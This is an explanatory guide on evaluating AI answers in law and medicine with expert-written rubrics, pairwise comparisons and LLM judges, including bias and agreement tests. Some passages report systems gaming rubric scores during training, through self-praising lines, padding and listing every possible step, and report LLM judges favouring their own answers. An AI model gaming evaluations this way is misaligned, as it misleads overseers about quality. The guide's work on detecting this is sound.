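Ranking systems by preference also hides how often their answers fail. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, ranked first by preference, although clinicians gave 18.0% of its answers a failing score for harmlessness. Llama 3.3 70B ranked second from last, with a failure rate of 6.8%. The systems faced different cases, and only some had to interpret ECG images, so these figures don't show that GPT-OSS is more dangerous. A buyer needs both the rank and the failure rate, for systems that answered the same questions.

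Elhassan and colleagues tried to correct the ranking by reversing every label where the clinician had scored the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy, then refitting the Bradley-Terry model. This changed the order of the systems, but the method reverses at most about 6% of labels and doesn't help with pairs in which both answers are unsafe.

### Matching the form to the purpose

Comparisons are better for ranking systems, provided that many experts each judge a few pairs. The planner should check how far length explains the results by calculating each system's win rate separately for pairs in which its answer was longer and pairs in which it was shorter. If a system wins only when its answer is longer, its rank may reflect length rather than quality. Length doesn't always change the ranking, though. In *MedArena* (2026), clinicians compared systems on their own medical questions.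 They cited depth and clarity more often than accuracy as reasons for their choices, yet the ranking stayed stable after the researchers controlled for length and formatting.

In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), LLM judges ranked systems more reliably by comparing answers than by scoring them one at a time, but their verdicts depended partly on which answer came first. Human raters may have the same bias, so half of them should see each order. If rubric scores already exist, adjusting for how strictly each judge scores may provide much of the benefit of comparisons. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), a study of model judges, the advantage of comparisons disappeared after a similar correction.

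The planner needs rubric marks for an audit because someone has to be able to explain the result to a regulator or to the hospital that bought the system. Nagl notes that German law entitles exam candidates to the essential reasons for their grade, and a bare preference doesn't include reasons. He also argues that a criterion should credit sound reasoning and not only the expected conclusion, and that answers taking a route its author didn't foresee should go to an expert. The reply about the housing inspector would be one such answer.

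Comparisons can help test a rubric before an audit begins. The planner can have two or three experts compare 20 pairs of answers, check whether the rubric totals put each pair in the same order, and ask the experts about every mismatch. Some mismatches will come from a missing criterion, and others from the experts simply liking the longer answer. This preparation is worthwhile when the rubric will be used for many answers, because writing one is slow. Nagl reports that each item in PLawBench, a Chinese legal benchmark, took about three expert hours, including its rubric.

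Safety checks need a question about each answer by itself, such as "Could someone who followed this be seriously harmed?" The planner should also list in advance the faults that fail an answer regardless of its other content because, according to Nagl, examiners disagree about which errors should do so. In the tenant's case, telling her to stop paying would be one such fault. Under the scoring formula, reply A offset the penalty for that advice with points for a letter and some photographs, which a fail rule would prevent. The planner should report the share of answers that fail, not the average score.

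The choice between comparisons and rubric scores is least settled for training data. Yang and colleagues didn't train any systems, but they cite studies in which training on rubric scores worked better than training on a reward model's scores. Comparisons are cheaper, but a reward model fitted to them may learn to favour length, as could happen with the lawyers' comparisons in JudgmentBench. A reasonable compromise is to have experts choose the better answer first and then mark both for the listed faults. The developer can reverse the label when only the preferred answer has such a fault. When both do, she needs to replace one with a safe answer, because comparing two dangerous answers can only teach the reward model which is less bad.

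*LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test set for legal reward models, derives comparisons from rubric scores. Annotators with legal training wrote rubrics, and rules or a language model scored candidate answers against them. The researchers selected pairs with a clear gap in score, had an annotator check each preference against the rubric, and kept only the pairs on which the annotator agreed with the automatic scores. This produces clean labels but discards the disagreements, and in some of those the annotator will have seen something that the scoring missed. A planner who copies the method should have a second expert read the discarded pairs, because they are the best place to look for criteria that the rubric lacks.

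## Building a judge from expert rubrics

Having a lawyer mark legal answers costs about $10 per answer. If a language model does the marking, experts write the criteria once and the planner can apply them to any number of answers. For *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) had professionals write criteria for 80 reports in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. The LLM judge the researchers chose marked half of the benchmark's 7,347 pairs of answers and criteria for $0.70. The experts spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, including inventing it and marking three answers, which would cost $1,250 to $2,500 per task at $125 an hour. Nearly all the money goes into the experts' work, and a fault in their criteria affects every answer the judge marks.

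### Writing criteria that a model can mark

A professional first lists what a good answer to each question must contain and avoid. Chen and colleagues class criteria by source, so the professional can look for them in the question, in faults in earlier answers, and in the standards of the profession. For the tenant with the broken heating, the question calls for a plain answer on whether she can stop paying rent. An earlier answer told her to stop paying, so the rubric penalises that advice. The criteria on written notice and payment to the court come from state law, and a lay author would probably leave them out.

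Some teams save time by having a model draft the rubric. For *XpertBench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted criteria from each question and an expert's reference answer, and experts then rewrote the drafts. ProfBench banned language models at this stage too. An expert who edits a draft can correct what it contains but may not notice what it lacks, just as physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages missed most of the planted errors and omissions. It is safer for experts to write their own list before they see the draft.

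A second expert then reviews the list. ProfBench's reviewers marked 41.4% of the professionals' criteria as needing improvement at some stage. For *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two annotators wrote separate lists for each question without seeing any answers, and a senior reviewer kept only the criteria that had consensus. This removes personal preferences, but it could also remove a criterion about a serious risk that only one expert remembered. Before dropping a criterion, the reviewer should check it with the expert who left it out.

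A grader has to be able to mark each criterion as met or not met. Liu and colleagues required every criterion to contain a single requirement, to be clearly true or false of an answer, and to name the concrete content. When the criterion names the content, the judge doesn't have to supply the professional knowledge. A judge needs to know the state's law to apply "explains the withholding rules correctly", but only needs to read carefully to apply "says that she has to pay the rent to the court". ProfBench's judge doesn't even receive the question. One of its finance criteria requires the report to state that breaching a fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating, which almost anyone can check. Another requires the report to present findings "clearly to allow for effective use", which leaves the judge to decide what counts as clear.

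Specific criteria also seem to help experts agree on marks. When two more experts re-marked 1,127 of the ProfBench pairs, Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.912. It was about 0.37 for the HealthBench physicians, but they were marking different material. A high kappa shows that experts agree on whether an answer meets the criteria, but not that they would have written the same criteria.

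Experts then weight each criterion, from 1 to 4 in ProfBench and from 1 to 10 in XpertBench. Even a weight of 10 can't replace a rule that fails an answer outright. XpertBench tasks average 17 criteria, and if the other 16 have an average weight of 5, an answer that misses only the criterion weighted 10 still scores 80/90, or 89%. XpertBench's formula also has no deductions, so an expert who wants to discourage a fault has to reward its absence, for example with "does not tell her to simply stop paying". An answer with nothing useful in it would earn those points too, which is a reason to prefer penalties.

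Finally, the judge marks the answer, either one criterion per request or the whole list at once. Separate requests should reduce the halo effect, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that the cost rises far less than the number of requests. A short program, rather than the judge, should then work out the final verdict from the marks, since it can apply the experts' weights and fail rules exactly. Zhang and colleagues describe a judge that noticed an answer failing an essential requirement and still preferred it for its better explanation.

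### Four routes and what each needs from experts

The cheapest option is to give a general model the finished rubric. Experts supply only the criteria, and the planner can switch to a better model when one appears. The model won't know human raters' unwritten conventions, such as how weak an answer must be to get a low mark. Rao and Callison-Burch found signs of this in ratings on scales with several levels. In six of seven sets, the LLM judges gave lower scores on average than people did. On learners' essays, three LLM judges chose the human raters' level only 14% to 30% of the time, while one human rater matched the others 51% of the time. Yes-or-no criteria probably leave less room for such conventions.

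A planner can try to convey the conventions by adding an expert-scored example as an anchor. Liu and colleagues call their version ShotJudge, and it has four steps for each question:

1. GPT-5 writes an answer.
2. Experts mark that answer on every criterion, without knowing its source, and write a reason for each mark.
3. Senior experts check the marks and reasons.
4. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the question, the rubric, GPT-5's answer with the experts' marks and reasons, and a new answer to mark.

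ShotJudge's agreement rate with experts minus its disagreement rate was 52.0%, which would mean 76% agreement if there were no ties. Liu and colleagues report that this was significantly better than a judge without the expert-marked example. But each example applies to only one question, so every new question needs more expert marking. This labour limited their main test to 245 of 1,346 tasks. An example may also help less with an answer that takes a different approach from GPT-5's.

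The third route is to fine-tune a model on many expert marks to learn how experts generally apply criteria. *RubriX* (2026) presents a judge that developers can fine-tune, which picks one of the permitted marks directly instead of writing out a verdict. Its test data include physicians' marks from HealthBench and 17,365 yes-or-no marks from the lawyers in JudgmentBench. At those lawyers' median time and $125 an hour, collecting that many marks would cost at least $15,000, so this route suits an organisation that already has the marks or will judge answers for years. Fine-tuning also teaches the model the experts' mistakes and any norm that most of them share.

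Judges that return only a mark are cheap to run. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, the LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as two mark-only models. One of these, Perplexity's Decider, is a fine-tuned open model that matched the essay raters' level about half the time, as often as a human rater did. This doesn't prove that fine-tuning taught Decider the raters' conventions, since the other mark-only model did no better on the essays than the LLM judges.

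Rubric criteria can also come from comparing answers. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that adds criteria while a system is in training. The system and an earlier version of it answer the same question. A language model, o3-mini, lists the differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover and turns the useful ones into weighted criteria. It does this for eight pairs and removes duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria. A separate model then marks the answers against both the old and new criteria.

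Experts supply only the starting rubric here, because o3-mini makes the comparisons. The model can therefore add a criterion that a professional would reject, and it can't add one about a risk that neither answer mentions. Professionals could make the comparisons instead. A physician's one-line reason for preferring an answer can serve as a draft criterion, which a second physician can review like any other.

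| Route | What experts supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| General model with the rubric | Criteria and weights | Doesn't know unwritten conventions |
| Expert-scored example | Criteria, plus marks and reasons for one answer to each question | Needs new expert work for every question |
| Fine-tuned model | Criteria and thousands of marks | Copies the experts' mistakes |
| Criteria from comparisons | A starting rubric, and ideally a review of the additions | A model decides what is worth adding |

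Most planners should start with a general model and add scored examples where its marks are consistently too strict or too lenient.

### What human-written criteria add

RubricBench measures how much a judge's accuracy depends on who writes its criteria. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the one they preferred. Zhang and colleagues tested each judge with no criteria, then with criteria it wrote itself, then with human-written criteria, and kept everything else the same. They measured preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge picked the answer that people preferred.

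| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human-written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Zhang and colleagues report a gain of about 27%, which is the difference between a judge's accuracy with human-written criteria and its accuracy with criteria it wrote itself. The difference was 27.1 percentage points for DeepSeek-v3.2 and ranged from 22.1 to 28.3 across all seven judges. Apart from DeepSeek-v3.2, the judges gained only 2 to 7 points from writing their own criteria.

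*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) uses a typical procedure for a judge that writes its own rubric. The judge reads only the question, sketches what a strong answer needs and how answers are likely to fail, and writes four to seven checks. Anything the sketch misses will also be missing from the rubric. In one RubricBench example, a user asked what 120,000 would save over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human-written criteria rewarded an answer that asked for the rate. The model-written criteria checked only the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3%.

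Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% however many model-written rubrics were sampled, but reached 75.4% with two human-written criteria and 85.3% with eight. A planner with little expert time should therefore have experts write a few essential criteria for each question rather than polish a long list from a model. Five automatic methods recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and the best of them started from general criteria that people had curated.

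Human criteria would probably add less than 27 points in an ordinary evaluation. Zhang and colleagues selected pairs in which the rejected answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, or in which models had reasoned badly. This made some judges without criteria do worse than guessing and left more room for human criteria to help. The questions covered chat, coding, science, instruction following and safety, but not law or medicine. The gain could be larger in a profession, where a model is less likely to guess what matters, but RubricBench did not test this.

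When one model writes the criteria, they may also favour its own answers. Wang and colleagues criticise DeepResearch Bench, an earlier benchmark in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both the criteria and the reference answers, then scored above 97%, by far the best result. On ProfBench's human-written criteria it scored 60.3%, behind GPT-5 (65.9%) and o3 (61.4%). ProfBench's tasks were also different and harder, so who wrote the criteria explains only part of the fall.

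XpertBench suggests that expert work can remove the advantage a model gets from judging its own answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted some of the benchmark's criteria and did all the judging, but its own answers came last of 14 systems, with 38.2%. Most of the other systems were newer, but a judge that strongly favoured its own answers would not have ranked them last. Favouritism was also small when models only applied criteria written by people. As a ProfBench judge, o3 scored its own answers 2.0 points higher than the experts did, and two other systems' answers 0.5 and 0.8 points higher.

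### Qualities that a list leaves out

Even a careful expert leaves things out of a rubric. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a chemistry question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that gives credit for saying that limewater turns milky. One answer also says that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which is useful, while another adds an irrelevant detail about solubility. Both get full marks, so training on the score doesn't teach the system to prefer the useful addition.

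They also work out how much such gaps can distort training. Suppose that an answer's true value is the weighted sum of every criterion that matters, including those nobody wrote down. Training adjusts the system in some direction g, which would be different if the score included everything. Their result is

size of (g with all criteria − g with the rubric) ≤ C × total weight of the unwritten criteria

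where C depends on the system in training and not on the rubric. Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit, and adding an important one lowers it most. But nobody can calculate the limit for a real rubric, because the total on the right is the weight of things nobody thought of.

The formula also assumes that an answer's value is the sum of separate yes-or-no items, but some qualities depend on the answer as a whole. An argument can contain every required point and still be unpersuasive. A reply to the tenant could meet the criterion by saying that she has to pay the court, then confuse her three paragraphs later by implying that she can keep the money. Physicians rating single sentences had the same problem with relevance, which they could judge only from the whole answer.

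One remedy is to combine the rubric with a direct comparison. Yifei, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchQA*, tested this on research questions. Their judge compared two answers twice, with the order reversed the second time, and scored how fully each answer covered about eight criteria, from 0 to 4 each. The score for each answer was

4 × (comparisons won, out of 2) + sum of its coverage scores

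If the judge prefers one answer in both presentation orders, that answer gets 8 points, the same as for fully covering two criteria. The other answer can still win if it leads by more than 8 points on coverage. If the judge's preference changes with the order, each answer gets 4 points, so coverage determines the winner.

Thirty-one researchers in eight fields also chose between answers from two systems. GPT-4.1-mini agreed with their majority choice 71% of the time using comparisons alone and 74% using the combined score. The researchers agreed with one another 84% of the time, so the rubric cut the gap between the model's agreement rate and theirs from 12.7 percentage points to 9.6. The gain is modest, but the rubrics took little work to make because a model extracted the criteria from published survey articles. Criteria written by experts might add more.

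Even with the comparison added, long answers still earn extra points. When Yifei and colleagues removed a 250-word guideline, one system's average answer grew from 267 to 1,431 words and its coverage rose from 76.2% to 85.3%. A planner should set a length limit or penalize padding in the rubric.

### Training a system against the list

Rezaei and colleagues compared several training signals on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. They had human-written rubrics for 1,500 everyday questions and for 1,864 expert questions in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. The last column below gives the win rate on AlpacaEval, a public test of general instructions, adjusted for answer length.

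| Training signal | Rubric score, everyday questions | Rubric score, expert questions | AlpacaEval win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4 | 33.6 | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| A judge's overall score | 58.8 | 36.7 | 42.2 | 26.9 |
| Model-written criteria | 58.8 | 37.1 | 39.5 | 28.2 |
| Human-written criteria | 61.0 | 39.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| Human-written criteria plus new ones from comparisons | 63.2 | 41.5 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

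Training on human-written criteria gave scores about two points higher than training on model-written ones on both rubric measures. The test rubrics were human-written too, so they may favour a system that learned from rubrics of the same kind. A greater concern is that most of the gain on AlpacaEval seems to have come from longer answers. Training on human-written criteria raised the win rate by 16 points, but the length-adjusted rate was no higher than the starting model's. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with known answers, model-written criteria did slightly better than human-written ones (36.6% against 36.2%). Language models did all the judging, so the experiments can't show whether experts would prefer the new answers.

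The new criteria from comparisons gave a smaller but more convincing improvement, because the win rate rose even after the adjustment. AlpacaEval scores were much higher when o3-mini was shown two answers to compare than when it was shown one (55.0 against 48.1), but expert rubric scores were nearly the same (41.5 against 40.9).

A fixed rubric becomes less reliable as training goes on. Rezaei and colleagues cite a study in which systems learned to praise themselves in lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant", and the judge often believed them. A system trained on the tenant's rubric could learn to list every step a tenant might ever take, so that some part of its answer meets each criterion. Initial rubrics do little to prevent this because they mostly describe what a good answer contains and include fewer criteria for faults.

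General rules that apply to every question are one defence, but adding them to the human-written criteria lowered the everyday score from 61.0 to 59.4 and raised the expert score only from 39.2 to 39.7. Criteria drawn from the system's latest answers can target a trick it has just learned. For example, some of the criteria that o3-mini added penalised answers for listing too much.

Experts can't review new criteria at every training step, but they can read a sample of high-scoring answers between training runs and write a penalty for each trick that raises the score without improving the answer. The developer should also keep some questions out of training and have experts compare the system's old and new answers to them. If the rubric score keeps rising but the experts no longer prefer the newer answers, the system is probably learning to satisfy the rubric without answering better, and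 the developer should stop training and revise the criteria.

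## Testing whether the judge can replace expert comparisons

A cheap judge saves money only if its marks lead to the decisions that experts would have made. Some researchers compare the judge's mark on each criterion with an expert's. Others check whether it ranks whole answers or AI systems in the same order as experts do. Judges have often matched experts on single criteria but ranked systems differently from them.

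### Agreement on single criteria

*PRBench*, the benchmark of legal and financial questions with expert-written rubrics, provides some of the most favourable evidence. To choose a judge, it had two experts and three language models mark answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 tasks. Each task had 17 or 18 criteria, so each expert and each model gave about 3,500 marks.

| Who marked | Cohen's kappa with an expert | Macro F1 with an expert |
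|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with an expert about as well as a second expert did. They scored slightly higher than the second expert on kappa and slightly lower on macro F1. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse on both measures, so giving a model a rubric doesn't always make it an adequate judge. The developers chose o4-mini because it was cheap to run.

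The judges had a lot of help from the rubric that experts had written for each task. The experts were told to include only criteria that most readers would mark the same way, and an independent expert later accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. The figures also describe only single marks. o4-mini went on to score 20 systems, and the figures don't show whether experts would have ranked those systems in the same order.

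Nagl describes similar results on two benchmarks. On 34 HealthBench criteria that physicians had settled by consensus, GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians was within the range of the physicians' agreement with one another. On Legal Research Bench, an American benchmark with yes-or-no criteria written by attorneys, models from three companies agreed with the attorneys at a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73, compared with 0.64 among the attorneys themselves.

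The Legal Research Bench judges look better than the attorneys, but Nagl warns that the two were measured differently. The researchers compared each judge with the majority verdict of three attorneys, and each attorney with another single attorney. A majority is right more often than its members, so any competent rater agrees with it more closely than with a single attorney. In the simple model of hidden right answers, if "met" and "not met" are equally common, attorneys who agree at a kappa of 0.64 are each right 90% of the time, and their majority is right 97% of the time. A fourth, equally accurate attorney would reach a kappa of about 0.76 with that majority. The judges were therefore probably a little less accurate than one attorney, at about 88%.

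Rubrics have also helped a judge grade whole answers. In a study of 205 student scripts from four American law school exams, a model with the professor's rubric gave grades that correlated at 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's, according to Nagl. The model did better with the rubric than with only an instruction to grade. When the professor regraded one question, the professor's two sets of grades were closer to each other than to the model's, but the difference was not significant.

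### Specialists and judges rank four clinical systems

The results are much less favourable when judges rank systems without a rubric. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that American physicians had put to OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians. The answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. In June 2026, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty, without knowing which systems had written them, and said which answer was better on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness.

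The researchers then had the three general models judge the same pairs. The models received the five questions that the physicians had answered and an instruction to act as an expert US physician, but no rubric for any question.

Feng and colleagues compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of systems and asks whether two rankings put that pair in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

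The score is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Four systems make six pairs, so ranking them on five qualities means ordering 30 pairs. The last column below is calculated from the published averages, assuming they cover all five qualities equally.

| Judge | Average tau | Orderings that matched the physicians' |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 of 30 |
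| Jury of models | −0.067 | 14 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 of 30 |

GPT-5.5 matched the physicians on only 12 of the 30 pairwise orderings of the systems, while guessing would match about 15. The physicians put OpenEvidence first on every quality, and Feng and colleagues report that the judges generally agreed about the best system. GPT-5.5 can't have agreed on every quality, because putting OpenEvidence first gets at least three of a quality's six orderings right, or 15 over all five qualities. It strongly favoured its own answers, particularly on accuracy and clinical utility, while the physicians ranked them last on all five qualities. Combining models into a jury did not remove the problem, and the jury matched the physicians less often than Gemini or Claude did alone.

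The physicians' ranking isn't a perfect standard either. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its pairs. On accuracy, its win rate was 23 percentage points below its loss rate when its answer was shorter, but two points above when its answer was longer. Physicians may have marked answers down for being short, in which case a judge that rated the short answers as accurate was sometimes right. Claude and Gemini were also nearly tied on accuracy, but swapping them lowered a judge's tau as much as ranking a clear loser above a clear winner.

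The physicians also agreed only modestly with one another. Feng and colleagues report agreement of 74% to 77%, but they counted two ratings as matching if they were within one step of each other on a five-point scale. Random ratings would match 52% of the time by this standard. Weighted kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the qualities and 0.09 for verifiability.

OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the respondents, and fewer than 2% of the physicians it emailed replied. However, none of the researchers is affiliated with the company, and OpenEvidence also came first among physicians without an account, though by a smaller margin. An earlier study, in which 12 physicians scored answers against standard rubrics, found general models ahead of specialised tools, including OpenEvidence. The two studies used different questions and methods, but a planner who wants a judge to reproduce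 "the expert ranking" still has to decide which experts and which questions to use.

### Judges that favour their own answers

Judges commonly seem to prefer their own answers, as GPT-5.5 does. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from four developers answer the same 620 questions. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question from best to worst, without being told which model had written each one.

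A model that ranks its own answer first may simply have written the best one. The researchers therefore kept the answer fixed and changed the judge:

rank bias = average place given by the other seven judges − place given by the answer's own model

If the other judges place a model's answer fifth on average and the model itself places it second, its bias is 3. The bias averaged 1.22 places across the eight models, and every model favoured itself. It ranged from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing the judges who had written each answer reduced the bias by only 0.09, so hiding the names does little to protect a test from this bias.

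The judges had no expert rubric, only five general criteria covering the same qualities that the physicians had rated. On a sample of 100 questions, removing those criteria left the bias almost unchanged at 1.26. Ansari and colleagues conclude that rubric design is not an effective way to control self-preference, but their experiment doesn't show this for expert rubrics. A criterion such as "How factually accurate is the response?" leaves the judge to supply the facts. A model that has learned a wrong dose will write that dose in its answer and then mark it as accurate. An expert-written criterion that states the right dose removes that source of bias, though not a preference for a familiar style. The judge in *ProfBench* was only two points more generous than the experts when it marked its own answers against criteria written by professionals.

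Ansari and colleagues found that a buyer would get different rankings from judges made by different developers. Their physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so the study doesn't yet show which judges were closest to expert opinion.

A smaller legal study suggests the same bias. In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (Aftahee, Farhad and colleagues, 2025), four models answered questions from a Bangladeshi Facebook group where lawyers give advice. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers on four general criteria without an expert rubric. It gave the highest average score to another Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash (3.77), followed by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini (3.61). Three licensed Bangladeshi lawyers considered GPT-4.1 Mini significantly better, a difference the judge did not find.

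The judge may have favoured a related model, but it and the lawyers may also have been rating different things. The lawyers rated whether it was safe to rely on the advice. The paper's abstract says that the judge did too, but the results section gives the judge's criteria as accuracy, completeness, conciseness and clarity. If the judge wasn't asked about safety, it can't be expected to reproduce a ranking that depends on it.

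### Judges with an answer key

Giving the judge the right answer helps, but not enough to make it equivalent to an expert. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) removed the multiple-choice options from some exam questions and had four models answer in their own words. Medical experts and a judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then decided whether each answer was correct, with the official answer but no rubric.

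The judge's kappa with the experts was 0.649. The experts' kappa with one another was 0.921, but this is based on only 15 shared questions and leaves out one of the six experts, whose verdicts differed from the rest. The judge was also more lenient, accepting 270 of 743 answers while the experts accepted 220. These totals and the kappa of 0.649 imply that the judge accepted about 83 answers that the experts had rejected and rejected about 33 that they had accepted.

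To find out why experts and AI judges disagreed, a senior physician examined 74 answers on which one expert had contradicted seven unanimous AI judges. The judges tended to accept an answer that contained the expected information even if the rest was wrong, and they usually accepted invented medical terms. When an answer addressed a different but reasonable reading of the question, experts often accepted it but the judges usually didn't. In three of the 74 cases, the official answer contradicted current medical knowledge, which probably caused some of the judges' mistakes.

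The gap was much larger on a Polish exam for members of the board that hears public procurement appeals. Nagl describes a study in which an AI judge scored three legal judgments written by models. The AI judge had the examining committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, and it gave the judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three, for errors it considered serious enough to invalidate the whole answer.

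Three answers from one exam can't show how often this happens, but the tenant's rubric had the same weakness, since points for other criteria offset the advice to stop paying rent. An examiner gives such an error the weight it deserves even if the criteria don't mention it. Nagl notes that nobody tested whether a rule defining these errors in advance would have caught the three failures, and a judge might have missed them even when given the rule.

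### How good agreement can produce the wrong ranking

Rubrics explain part of why some judges matched experts better than others. The judges that matched experts most closely had criteria written for each question, while the judges of the clinical systems and the Bengali answers had only general ones. GPT-4, which agreed with dietitians and psychologists less often than they agreed with one another, had no rubric. But the procurement judge had the committee's criteria and still failed, and GPT-5.4's rubric scores in JudgmentBench barely reproduced the lawyers' orderings. Nagl describes a judge that had only five general criteria but ranked ten systems for writing German court press releases almost as experts did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94.

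The other part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose systems A and B each answer a question whose rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. The experts find that A meets seven and B meets six. The judge gives A the same marks but credits B with two criteria that the experts marked "not met".

| | A | B | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7 | 6 | A |
| Judge | 7 | 8 | B |

The judge agrees with the experts on 18 of the 20 marks (90%), and kappa is 0.76, well above the 0.589 between the *PRBench* experts, yet the judge reverses the experts' ranking of the two systems. If it had instead wrongly credited one criterion to each system, agreement would still have been 90%, but A would have won, with 8 for A and 7 for B.

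The order depends on how the errors are divided between the systems:

judge's gap = experts' gap − (B's extra marks − A's extra marks)

In the example, this is 1 − (2 − 0) = −1. Inflation cancels out when it is equal for both systems, however large it is. In the worst case, every error favours the same system, and errors on 10% of all marks move the gap between two systems by 20 percentage points. So 90% agreement guarantees the right order only for systems more than 20 points apart, and leading systems rarely differ by that much.

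Adding questions doesn't remove this lean, just as it doesn't remove lay raters' bias. A judge is likely to make one-sided errors when one system is related to it or gives longer answers. In Ansari and colleagues' study, answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. Judges like those in the Polish medical study could also favor a system that adds a lot of wrong detail to a correct answer.

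Errors don't have to be one-sided. The judge for LexRubric, a Chinese legal benchmark with expert criteria, agreed with experts on single criteria at a kappa of 0.59, about the same as in *PRBench*. Its ranking of the systems matched the experts' with a tau of 0.80, meaning nine in ten pairs were in the same order if there were no ties. A judge with this level of agreement can therefore rank systems well or badly, so the planner has to test the ranking itself.

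### Testing the judge against a panel

What the judge has to prove depends on its job. Dropping the weakest of ten systems requires much less of it than choosing between the best two. Once she knows what the judge will decide, the planner can test it in five steps:

1. Take questions that nobody used to write the rubric or adjust the judge. Have at least three experts compare the same pairs of answers, without knowing who wrote them.
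2. Before seeing any results, set two margins: how far the judge may fall short of an expert, and how far it may lean towards any system.
3. Compare the judge with each expert in turn, as if it had taken that expert's place on the panel.
4. Check where its errors fall, by criterion and by system.
5. Test again when the judge, the rubric, the systems or the questions change.

The experts should make their comparisons before they see the rubric, so the test can show what the rubric leaves out. The judge marks both answers against the rubric, and the answer with the higher total counts as its choice.

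A judge should be tested on fresh questions because its results on the cases its developers used to improve it will overstate its performance. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, built a benchmark of medical second opinions from 300 published cases. They set aside 110 for physicians' ratings and for adjusting the judge, which then scored 3,040 reports on the other 190, so the systems' scores are independent of the adjustment. To test the judge as well, a planner should have physicians rate reports on some of the cases not used for adjustment, because agreement on the 110 would overstate how well the judge matches physicians.

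### Leaving out one expert at a time

The third step is the alternative annotator test. It holds the judge and the expert to the same standard, which avoids the unfair comparison in Legal Research Bench. Suppose three experts and a judge have compared the same pairs of answers. Experts 1 and 2 agree on 76% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 72%, and 2 and 3 on 70%. The judge agrees with Expert 1 on 74% of pairs, Expert 2 on 70%, and Expert 3 on 66%.

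| Expert left out | Her average agreement with the other two | Judge's average agreement with the same two | Judge's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 74% | 68% | 6 points |
| Expert 2 | 73% | 70% | 3 points |
| Expert 3 | 71% | 72% | None (1 point ahead) |

With a margin of five points, the judge could replace Expert 2 or Expert 3 but not Expert 1, who agrees with the others most often. The planner should decide beforehand whether the judge must come within the margin for every expert or only for most of them. If she decides afterwards, she will be tempted to choose the rule that the judge passes.

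The sample has to be large enough to tell a small shortfall in the judge's performance from chance. If the judge is exactly as good as the left-out expert and the two choose differently on 30% of pairs, the test needs up to about 740 pairs to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the judge is less than five percentage points worse. At $4.00 a comparison, having three experts compare every pair would cost about $8,900. A margin of ten points needs only about 190 pairs and costs $2,300, but it could let through a judge that is noticeably worse than an expert.

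The test is easier to pass when the experts agree less with one another. According to Nagl, the judge for LEXam, a benchmark of Swiss law exams, passed it against three experts whose weighted kappa was only 0.49. The judge had a professor's reference answer for each question. Passing means that the judge was comparable to the members of that panel, and a better panel might have exposed more of its mistakes. The planner should therefore also set a minimum for agreement among the experts, as Aftahee and colleagues did when they required a kappa of 0.60 from their lawyers.

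The test can also hide a legitimate minority view. Nagl describes a Thai study in which three examiners disagreed about a point the grading rules did not cover. Of 26 judges, 22 gave scores consistent with or close to the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's, which was also defensible. Such a judge would agree well with a panel's majority while applying one norm to every answer. The planner should separately examine the pairs on which the experts split and check whether the judge applies the norm in the written policy.

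### Checking the errors by criterion and by system

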